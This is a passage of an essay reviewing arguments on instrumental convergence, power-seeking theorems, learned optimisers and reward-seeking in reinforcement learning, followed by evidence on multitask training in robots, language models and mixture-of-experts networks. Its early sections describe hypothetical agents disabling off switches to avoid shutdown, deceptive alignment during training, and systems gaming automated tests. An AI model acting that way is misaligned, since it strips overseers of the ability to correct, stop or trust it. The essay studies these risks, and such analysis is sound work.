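Vamplew and colleagues' concern about powerful agents with a single reward belongs to an older argument that the danger comes from ordinary goals, not malicious ones. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies present unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system with a goal has reason to study and improve its own workings, and to decide how to trade off its aims. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers and must weigh one against the other. Economists call a scale that ranks outcomes in this way a utility function. The system then has reason to protect that function from changes, to keep itself running,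 and to gather resources and use them efficiently.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means: survival, keeping their goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. This claim is now known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom paired it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If that is right, making a system more intelligent won't by itself make its goals benign.

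### The premises of instrumental convergence

Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for every parcel it sorts and picks whichever plan earns the most points. It could sort 100 more parcels today, but its operator plans to switch it off after 20. Disabling the switch would take as long as sorting five parcels. The robot will disable the switch, even without any fear of death or dislike of its operator, because doing so earns 95 points rather than 20.

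For this to become a real danger, several things have to be true at once, and they depend on different properties of the system.

| Premise | Does it need breadth? | Does it need capability or autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| The system chooses actions for their effect on some future outcome | No, sorting parcels is enough | It must plan and choose at least some steps itself |
| Staying on, keeping its goal and gaining resources would help it reach that outcome | No, but the goal must leave room for more | No, this depends on the goal and the surroundings |
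| The system can work this out | Yes, in knowledge: it must represent its switch and its operator | It must reason well enough to connect them |
| It has actions that would secure these advantages | Yes, in reach: some actions must affect things outside the task | It needs autonomy, since a person approving each step could refuse |
| No rule, cost or trained habit outweighs the gain | No | No, this depends on the designers |
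| People would suffer from its success and cannot prevent it | No | It needs very high capability |

The argument applies to a system that knows about many things and can affect them, even if it doesn't perform many tasks. Even a narrow goal can make such a system dangerous. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls Marvin Minsky's remark, from around 1990, that a machine could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a chess-playing machine has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off.

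Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes this example. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its designers defined it, so the program can't pursue that goal by acting outside the space, however much computing power it has.

That is correct about Deep Blue, which compared only chess moves. A faster processor would never have added hiding the power cable to its options. But Omohundro's argument concerns a machine whose options include interfering with its off switch. The post anticipates the reply that designers might extend a program's search space. A language model that can run commands on a computer already has a very wide search space, because text can describe servers as easily as chess pieces. So more capability alone doesn't take a narrow program outside its domain, but broad knowledge and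 tools can.

### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally, without mathematical proofs. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a related result about agents that maximise reward in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

In a small example, an agent starts at a fork. Going left takes it to end state A, where it stays for good. Going right takes it to a junction from which it can reach one of three other end states, B, C or D. Suppose that each end state has a reward drawn at random from the same continuous range, that nothing else earns reward, and that the agent has plenty of time. The best policy is to go to whichever end state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so going right is best three times in four. If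 the junction led to 99 end states instead of three, going right would be best 99 times in 100.

Turner and colleagues measure the "power" of a position, roughly, by the reward an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2 because it leads to only one outcome. The junction has a power of 3/4 because an agent there can choose the best of three outcomes.

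The theorem also covers rewards that aren't evenly spread. Any four different numbers, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. State A gets the 9 in six of these, and going right is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with a suitable symmetry, in which the outcomes reachable by one action include a copy of those reachable by another. If the agent gives enough weight to the distant future, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller. Shutdown resembles the left branch because it keeps the agent in one state, when staying on would let it reach many. In this sense, the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown.

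The breadth of an agent's environment affects what "power" means for it. An agent confined to a chessboard would also tend to keep its options open, but only by keeping its pieces mobile. An agent that can affect bank accounts and computer networks could do so by holding on to money and access.

The counting resembles that in the no-free-lunch theorem, which also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling values among outcomes. If no free lunch can be dismissed because real problems are not random shuffles, this theorem calls for equal caution, since developers don't choose rewards at random. In the example, they could give state A the highest reward, and the best policy would then always go left. Counting reward functions is different from predicting the goals that training will produce.

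In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. They assumed that the agent learns a goal compatible with the rewards it received in training. Many goals are compatible, because those rewards leave open what would be rewarded in unfamiliar situations. The result therefore depends on which of these goals training tends to produce, and it fails if training reliably produces goals that make the agent stop when asked.

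Another objection is that trained systems are not optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replied in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) that optimality isn't essential. An agent that picks the best end state only 70% of the time, and each of the other three 10% of the time, still goes right three times in four when averaged over the 24 assignments. The argument depends on the agent being what they call retargetable, which means that the same decision process would aim at B, C or D as readily as at A if the rewards were different. An agent with a fixed habit of turning left is not retargetable, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to go right.

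A general-purpose optimiser meets this condition almost by definition, because it searches for ways to reach whatever objective it has. This links generality to danger more closely than anything in the original theorem does, but it doesn't establish whether training produces a system that searches in this way or one that has a large collection of habits. Turner raised this doubt himself in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and that a system can learn to do rewarded things without representing reward as a goal.

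Drexler similarly argues that rewards in reinforcement learning are information for the training process, not a measure of value to the agent. When DeepMind researchers trained agents on several Atari games, scaling and adding up the scores was not enough. They had to adjust the scores during training so that each game gave a useful learning signal. But Drexler doesn't conclude that such systems are safe. He describes a system with full access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

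### Bounded tasks

Drexler's main objection to instrumental convergence starts from Bostrom's own qualification that the shared means serve a wide range of goals, provided that the goals concern the future. Drexler argues that this range, though wide, includes only goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has been given, and a far more intelligent translator would have the same small task. Acquiring a data centre would waste resources without helping it finish. Developers could even use training to suppress off-task planning, since such planning uses computation and brings no benefit.

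He then uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the usual fears. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a superhuman system can serve a goal that ends in ten minutes. He holds that essentially all practical tasks are or can be bounded, including developing and monitoring other AI systems, and he bases a design for AI services on this claim.

If the warehouse robot's task is to sort 20 parcels and stop, the planned shutdown doesn't interfere with the task, so the robot has no incentive to disable the switch. But this limit works only if it is part of the objective the robot actually pursues. If training rewarded the robot for speed across thousands of shifts, it might have learned to favour whatever keeps parcels moving, regardless of its instructions.

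Minsky's chess example shows that a narrow subject isn't a sufficient limit either. One game of chess is a small task, but a system told to play "the best possible game" could always use more machinery to play better. A deadline and a fixed amount of computing power limit the task, as long as the system treats them as part of it and not as obstacles. Some useful work is also hard to limit tightly. A person who asks an agent to run a small business for a year wants it to protect its access to the accounts and keep a reserve of money, which are two of the means on Bostrom's list.

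Drexler also separates broad knowledge from broad goals. A good translation system needs knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives, though its task is still to turn one piece of text into another. It has the knowledge that instrumental convergence requires but no lasting goal and no way to act beyond its output, so it is an important exception to any simple rule that breadth is dangerous.

He accepts that the economy as a whole, with or without AI, tends to gather resources and improve technology. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and denies that they amount to a single agent with a will. They could still harm people, but he argues that they call for a different analysis from the one that applies to a scheming machine.

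### Learned optimisers

Drexler, with his bounded services, and Turner, with his collection of habits, both assume that a trained system might not pursue a lasting goal of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would instead produce a system that searches internally for ways to reach an objective. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser to distinguish it from the training process, which is also an optimiser.

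A navigation system could store the route from every address in a town to every other, or it could store a map and a procedure for finding routes. Storing routes is simpler if the system only ever has to handle three trips. But if it has to handle any of a million trips, the map and procedure are far more compact, and they also work for trips that never came up in training.

Hubinger and colleagues put this in a simple formula. An environment contains $P$ situations that each need a different policy, and doing well in one of them takes $x$ bits of optimisation, in the sense of narrowing down the possible outcomes. The training process can spend $y$ bits on finding an internal search procedure, which then supplies $f(y)$ bits in each situation while the system is running. Training has to do the rest, so the total it must supply is

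$$y + P\,(x - f(y))$$

Suppose a system needs 20 bits to handle each situation, and that 500 bits of training produce a search procedure that supplies 15 of those 20. With 10 situations, fixed rules require 200 bits of training and the search procedure requires 550. With 1,000 situations, fixed rules require 20,000 bits and the search procedure requires 5,500. The search procedure requires less training than fixed rules once there are at least 34 situations. More varied training can therefore favour internal search more strongly.

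The calculation leaves out the computation needed to run the system. Searching takes time, so pressure for quick answers favours fixed rules. The calculation also assumes that every situation needs its own policy, which is false if one policy works everywhere. And a single task can contain enough variety to favour search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) reported signs of this in the chess network Leela. On a selected set of puzzles, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Leela only plays chess, so a network can learn look-ahead without varied tasks, even if they encourage it.

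Internal search becomes a safety problem when its objective differs from the one developers trained for. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot trained to leave as little dust as possible on the floor, which might instead learn to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. The two objectives favour the same behaviour in training, but the robot might later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. A more capable search would pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

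"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a worse case, deceptive alignment. A system with a lasting objective that understands its training could behave well to stop training from changing that objective, then behave differently once the threat of modification has passed. To do this, the system must know about its own situation and care about what happens after training. The ability to search doesn't imply either of these, since a route-finder searches very well without representing itself or its future updates.

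### World models

Several of these arguments assume that a system has a usable model of its surroundings. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model, which they define as the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another.

The proof extracts these probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, a lever might release a ball 70% of the time. The agent is offered a choice between getting at most $k$ balls in 100 pulls and getting more than $k$. If $k$ is 20, a competent agent chooses "more than 20". If $k$ is 90, it chooses "at most 90". Its choice switches when $k$ is near 70, so someone who had never seen the lever could learn its success rate from the agent's choices. Repeating the procedure for other states and actions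 gives the whole model.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of an unchanging environment and can always get from any state to any other. For every goal made of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. The error in recovering a probability $p$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the lever, with $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. An agent that handles long goals well must therefore contain an accurate model, while one that only pursues immediate goals need not contain any. This argument does assume breadth, because the agent must succeed at every goal in a large family. It doesn't show that an agent that has mastered one long routine contains an accurate model.

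The result supports the premise that a general agent will know how its actions affect the world, including the off switch if that is part of its environment. It doesn't establish that the agent plans with this knowledge, or that it has any objective beyond the goals people give it. The theorem shows how to recover a world model from the agent's policy, so an impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense. The result also doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and the model could help people predict or check an agent's behaviour.

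### A toy model of reward-seeking

If a system learns an objective that works across many training tasks, that objective could be to get a high score. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what the scoring process rewards and acting to satisfy it, instead of simply doing the task. A programming system might fix a bug because the user asked, or it might work out what the automatic tests check and write code to pass them, though the result is often the same.

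*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, mathematically models when reinforcement learning favours the second kind of reasoning. It builds on the idea that training selects among "cognitive patterns", making those that go along with high reward more common. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an earlier post that describes these patterns as computations inside an AI that influence its actions.

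The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, reward-seeking or not. In a given environment, meaning one training task with its own scoring, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Here $p$, the tendency, is the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt. The reward-seeking skill $a$ is its average reward when it does, and the local skill $b$ is its average reward when it doesn't. Local skill represents habits that work in one environment but may not carry over to others. The skill gap is $a - b$.

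Suppose a model seeks reward in only one attempt in 1,000 at the start of training, and that these attempts earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.5. Reward-seeking earns more, but training seldom gets a chance to reinforce it. Let $p$ be the probability of reward-seeking, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average rewards with and without it. If training follows the gradient of average reward, and $p$ is a sigmoid function of the parameter being trained, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to $p(1-p)(a-b)$. That is about 0.0002 when $p$ is one in 1,000, and 0.05, or 250 times as much, when $p$ is one in two.

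Meanwhile, 999 attempts in 1,000 use the local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and also according to its "learnability", a measure of how quickly practice improves it. If the local skill climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 before reward-seeking has spread, the gap closes and reward-seeking stays rare. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage while the local skill improves slowly, or by starting level and improving fast enough to pull ahead.

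Adding environments changes this race because what is learned in one can transfer to others. Suppose that a tenth of every increase in the tendency to think about reward carries over to each of the other environments. With 101 identical environments, the tendency in each one grows by its own increase plus a tenth of the increase from each of the 100 others, or 11 times the original amount. If local skills don't transfer, they improve no faster than before. In the symmetric version of the model, adding environments therefore has the same effect as learning this tendency faster in a single environment.

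If the reward-seeking skill transfers much better than local skills do, adding environments always helps reward-seeking, and in most cases adding enough of them makes it win. If the skill transfers about as well as the tendency itself, adding environments helps reward-seeking when it already has an advantage or is very quick to learn.

*Physics of RL* uses "critical diversity" to mean the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking prevails. Each tenfold drop in a model's initial tendency to seek reward increases this number by about the same factor. A low initial tendency therefore delays reward-seeking, but a large enough variety of environments can overcome it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's properties before reinforcement learning shape what it becomes.

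A more realistic simulation represented up to 10,000 environments as points in a space, with less transfer between points that were farther apart. It varied the environments' starting skills and learning speeds at random. Critical diversity followed the same pattern in three differently shaped spaces, but its absolute values mean little because the simulation rescaled each space to bring critical diversity near a chosen value. The result also depended on two conditions that would be most worth checking in a real system. Reward-seeking had to be an advantage on average, and it had to transfer at least as well as direct skills.

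The post describes several of the model's other assumptions as strong and unrealistic. The model treats reward-seeking as all or nothing, represents the tendency by a single number in each environment, and adds up transfers linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a system when it does think about reward, although a programmer who learns to write better code would surely also get better at passing tests. Relaxing that assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. The model further assumes that both skills can in principle become perfect, and that training runs on all environments at once until nothing changes.

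### Objections to the toy model

One commenter wanted the toy model to include how hard a skill is to learn and keep. If reward-seeking is an easy skill that works everywhere, training should settle on it whatever the starting tendency. If it depends on skills specific to each environment anyway, training would work better by improving those skills without the extra reasoning. The toy model can't distinguish these cases, which lead to opposite predictions.

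The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. This weakens the argument that varied training leads to danger. Varied training favours whatever works across environments, and working out what the user intended might transfer as widely as guessing what the grader will reward. In the model, reward-seeking has an advantage over working out the user's intent only if it scores higher, which happens when the scoring process rewards something other than what the developers wanted. Another commenter thought the post formalised the intuition well, and added that narrower drives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

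In another exchange, the author agreed that the model doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. If a developer rewards a health assistant according to the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, the assistant might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise for ever, or suggest sensible routines, as intended. Forcing the user to exercise raises the measured quantities without any reasoning about the reward signal, so a system that never reasons about reward could still do great harm. A reward-seeker could also suggest the sensible routines.

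The commenter also argued that the post conflates whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it can influence. A system that plans ahead but takes its reward process as fixed could still produce the forced exercise. Reward-seeking is therefore only one way broad training can produce a dangerous optimiser. As a partial remedy, one reader proposed rewarding systems for staying on task as well as for getting the right result.

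### Varied training on a fixed budget

The toy model trains every environment until nothing changes, so adding environments also adds training. Developers have limited budgets, so in practice they must choose whether to spend the same amount of computing on a few environments or on many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) addresses the training pressures involved in this choice. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any feature of a model's behaviour or reasoning, including reward-seeking. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

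The framework predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across environments. If a million attempts are divided evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practised at most 100,000 times. With 10,000 environments, that limit falls to 100. A strategy that works everywhere can be practised on all million attempts in both cases. Similarly, in Baxter's result on shared representations, the work of learning the shared part is divided among all the tasks. The mechanism that makes broad training efficient may therefore also spread unintended habits.

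Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines and models, which gives it a firmer basis than the toy model does. Their prediction is still conditional, because it applies to every strategy that works across environments, not specifically to reward-seeking. Whether reward-seeking spreads in a particular model depends on how much reward it gets and how well it transfers in that model, and measurements so far differ. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it grew during the training of one OpenAI model, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

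## Experiments that train one network on many tasks

The value of broad training depends on how well learning on one task carries over to another, which researchers can measure directly. In the basic experiment, researchers train one network on a single task and an identical network on several, with the same budget, and then score both on each task separately. If the network trained on several tasks does better on a task, the other tasks have produced transfer, and if it does worse, they have produced negative transfer.

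### How tasks conflict

Suppose a network has a single adjustable number, $w$, which is also its output. In task A the right output is 1, and in task B it is −1. The network's errors, or losses, are

$$L_A = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_B = (w+1)^2$$

Two specialised networks, one with $w = 1$ and the other with $w = -1$, would each make no error on their own task. A single network that serves both tasks equally does best at $w = 0$, where its loss on each task is 1.

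Training changes $w$ according to the slope of each loss, called its gradient. At $w = 0$ the two gradients are −2 and 2, so they cancel and learning stops, although the network has solved neither task. At $w = 5$ the gradients are 8 and 12, so training on either task would lower $w$. If three-quarters of the examples come from task A, the lowest average loss moves to $w = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B.

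Giving the network an input that identifies the task removes the conflict. Let $t$ be 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and let the output be $w$ times $t$. Then $w = 1$ gives the right answer for both tasks. For most real networks, the ordinary input already identifies the task, since a French sentence looks different from an English one. These networks still need enough parameters to hold both solutions, and training still has to find those solutions.

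### The first results

Rich Caruana's 1997 paper "Multitask Learning" made an early case for training one network on several tasks. In one experiment, a network estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying more accurately when it was also trained to predict their laboratory test results. "Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction" (2023) traces the approach to Caruana, but warns that a shared network can do worse than separate ones.

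In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained 31 networks of the same size, one for every combination of five vision tasks: labelling objects, estimating distance, estimating which way each surface faces, finding distinctive points and finding edges. They used about 3.9 million images from scans of buildings. The table compares the shared networks with single-task ones in a small design of about 4 million parameters. Positive numbers mean that sharing reduced the total error.

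| Computation allowed for the single-task networks | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets as much as the shared network | −7.56% | −7.23% | −10.69% | −19.00% |
| All together get as much as the shared network | −1.15% | +4.23% | +4.86% | +0.34% |

The five-task network is therefore much worse than the specialists if together they get five times its computation, but about as good if they get the same total.

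When Standley and colleagues used a network about four times as large, the average effect of pairing two tasks rose from −1.15% to +13.54%. They concluded that tasks are much more likely to benefit from each other in the larger network, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Ten pairs give 20 results, one for each task in each pair, and 12 of these were improvements, up from 11 in the smaller network. Five very large gains account for the whole average, and the other 15 results average slightly below zero.

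In 2022 DeepMind trained Gato, a single network of 1.2 billion parameters, on a far wider variety of tasks. The 604 tasks included playing Atari games, captioning images, holding a conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of them, Gato reached at least half the score of the experts whose recordings it had learned from. This showed that a network could learn very different skills with one set of parameters. But the main comparison was with those experts rather than with the same network trained on one task, so it doesn't show whether learning some tasks improved Gato's performance on others.

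### Similarity between tasks

People are poor at guessing which tasks will help each other when one network is trained on both. Estimating distance and estimating surface direction both concern three-dimensional shape, yet in Standley and colleagues' small network, training them together slightly worsened their combined performance. The best partner for surface direction was edge-finding. Training on surface direction improved the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but performance on surface direction itself usually fell. How well a pair worked in the small network barely predicted how well it worked in the large one (the correlation was 0.08).

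Robots provide a more dramatic case. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained a single policy to make 16 simulated robots walk, and compared it with a separate policy for each. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded attempts and their rewards without making new attempts of its own. When the recordings came from expert walkers, sharing made almost no difference (an average score of 63.35, against 63.30 for separate policies). When 70% of each robot's data came from the clumsy early phase of training, individual robots fared very differently:

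| Robot | Legs | Separate policy | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.76 | 52.39 |
| Badger | 4 | 15.98 | 40.53 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.00 | 47.81 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.47 | 6.00 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.93 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 16 | | 39.42 | 37.57 |

The results behind this average include a near-fourfold improvement and two complete collapses. Abe and colleagues blame the collapses on conflicting gradients. They measured how closely the direction of each robot's gradient matched the others', and found that robots with more closely aligned gradients gained more from sharing. The correlation was 0.815, but it is based on only the six robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points. Better evidence comes from all the pairs of robots, where similar bodies tended to produce aligned gradients (a correlation of 0.63), and from an attempt to fix the problem.

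To fix this, they sorted the robots into groups with similar bodies, based on the layout of their joints and feet and how their motors act, and updated the policy one group at a time. The average score rose from 37.57 to 51.98. Random groups barely helped, and groups based mainly on the number of legs made things worse. Part of the gain came from the extra updates that grouping involves, because the ungrouped policy reached 44.20 with the same number of updates. The remaining gain of about 8 points suggests that conflict was part of the problem.

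Some conflicts come from how engineers describe a task. *SPACE* (2026) reports an attempt to teach one robot arm, the FR3, with demonstrations from another, the UR5. A policy that learned the UR5's motor commands never succeeded on the FR3 at a task with a cloth, because the arm did not reach far enough. A policy that instead learned how far the hand moved, with an added component to convert those movements into commands for the FR3, succeeded 92% of the time. Neither policy had FR3 demonstrations. As with the label $t$ in the one-parameter example, a better description removed a conflict that more data of the same kind might not have removed.

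A shared writing system is a reasonable guide to which languages can be trained together. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and scored how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others. A score of zero means that a model trained half on each language needs twice as much text as a single-language model to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helps nor hurts. In models of 2 billion parameters, the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the typical pair interfered even when it shared a script. English was the most useful partner, among the best five for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals.

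### The amount of data for each task

A task with few examples has the most to gain from being trained alongside other tasks, as Baxter's bound on shared representations would suggest. An early test used Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a policy trained on the pooled data beat the original methods in four of five settings with little data, but where data was plentiful, it did not beat a policy trained for the specific robot.

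*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, compared a robot policy pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 tasks, with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials in which the person running the robot did not know which policy was in control. Without further training, the broad policy showed no clear difference from the specialist in five of eight real-world comparisons and did worse in the other three. An error in data processing, which the team found later, may have lowered its performance.

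After fine-tuning on the task in question, however, the policy beat the specialist when the team combined the results across tasks, and its advantage was clearest in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation it was measurably better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when conditions differed from those in training. For setting a breakfast table, which was not in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. The most successful policy was therefore one trained on many tasks and then specialised for one. It had also seen far more data than the specialist, so the experiment measures the value of extra data from other tasks, not the best use of a fixed amount.

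Pretraining doesn't always help much. On the 11 tasks in *DexJoCo* (2026), with 100 demonstrations each, the large pretrained model π0.5 had the highest overall success rate, but a network of about 100 million parameters trained from scratch did comparably well. Training on several tasks together doesn't always help when data is scarce, either. When Standley and colleagues cut their training images to 5% of the original number, pairing tasks helped in only 8 of 20 cases.

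Variety matters more when the aim is to handle something new. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes training policies on 6, 12 or 18 of the 24 possible pairs of four types of robot arm and six types of hand, with the same total amount of practice. Every training set included all the arms and all the hands. Training on 18 pairs instead of 12 raised success by 45.53 percentage points on six pairs left out of every training set. In *OmniAct* (2026), which used about 800,000 computer-generated robot bodies, training on half of them lowered success by 6.5%, and training on an eighth by 26.8%. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which policies trained to walk with roughly a thousand varied bodies could control two real robots that were not among them. These results are strong evidence for varied training when developers can't predict which robot a customer will own.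 They are less informative about whether a policy for one known robot should share its training with others.

### Network size and the mix of data

Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each one, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to it:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

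Here $L$ is the loss on one language, $K$ the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text per language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent $\phi$ was 0.11, so each extra language takes up some of the model's capacity. The exponent $\psi$ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as more languages are added.

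According to this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That takes about 3.84 times the computation. Training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much. Training one shared model therefore saves only about 4% of the computation. Its bigger advantage is that the developer then runs one slightly larger model instead of four.

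Small models can do much worse as tasks are added. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies the conversion of informal spellings, such as those in text messages, into standard ones. For a model of fixed size, the best number of languages averaged 2.5. With 12 languages, performance had fallen by about 40%, even though each new language came with its own data. When the total amount of data was capped, the fall was about 52%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of interference between languages from the effect of having too few parameters.

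Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, seem to contradict this. They raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 in models of 3 billion parameters and found no significant harm to performance. English always made up 40% of the text, and the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 languages. But the added languages are rare and contribute little text in their natural proportions. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. The increase was small, but it shows that the number of languages matters less than how much of the training each one gets.

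The effect of adding English also depended on how the training budget was set. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), the model got worse at other languages once English took up more than about 40% of the text. When Foroutan and colleagues instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the total without harming performance in those languages. The harm in the first case therefore came from reducing the data in other languages rather than from the English itself.

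In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and on calling software tools, in 220 runs. Adding a second language to English improved results in English in 75% of cases, with a median gain of 3.4 points in arithmetic and 0.88 in tool use. The second language's training data was a full translation of the English examples, so the bilingual models saw no new problems but trained on twice as many examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra practice rather than from the second language itself.

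### Specialists inside one network

A network can also reduce conflict by using different parameters for different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a router and a set of small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the router scores the experts and activates only the few that score highest. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) built models with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active at a time, so each token uses about 1 billion of the model's 14 billion parameters.

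Goldfeder and colleagues regard routing as an admission that sharing every parameter doesn't work, and argue that these models do best "through internal specialization". Routing seems to help. After 130 billion tokens of training, Wang, Bhagia and Min's standard mixture-of-experts model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, while an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters scored 33.0%. But the routed model has about 14 times as many parameters in total, so it may do better simply because it can store more.

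A user who only needs mathematics cannot keep just the experts most relevant to it and delete the rest of a standard model's experts without lowering its scores. Keeping the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 15. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of Specialization*, which examines three existing models. They sorted the MMLU questions into nine fields, such as physics and law, and found that the most heavily used experts were largely the same in every field, with an average overlap of about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The true overlap could be lower, because they normally recorded the routing at the last token of each question, which may look much the same in any subject.

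Other researchers have found finer specialisation. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that a few experts strongly prefer one source of text, but that most receive a mixture close to the overall average. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts perform narrow operations, such as handling word endings or sentence structure, though some in the middle and later layers deal with a particular field, including one that handles legal and patent citations. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds some specialisation by field among individual neurons within experts that serve several fields.

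*EMO* also provides the most direct test of whether dividing the work by subject improves performance. Its modified training sends all the tokens in a document to experts from the same pool. Since a document usually sticks to one subject, the experts came to group by subject, and a user could then delete three-quarters of them with a drop of about 1 point. The grouping did not improve the complete model overall, which scored 42.8% on MMLU, against 42.4% for the standard version, and did slightly worse on the other four sets of tests.

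Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that different parts of these models do different things, but wrong if they mean that the models perform well because they are divided internally by subject. In a standard model, the experts learn together from all the data and most subjects depend on the same core group, so the model is a poor example of a collection of separate specialists. Their claim is also difficult to refute. They predict that a general system will not match a protein-folding specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", so they could count any general system that succeeded as a specialised one.

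### When budgets differ

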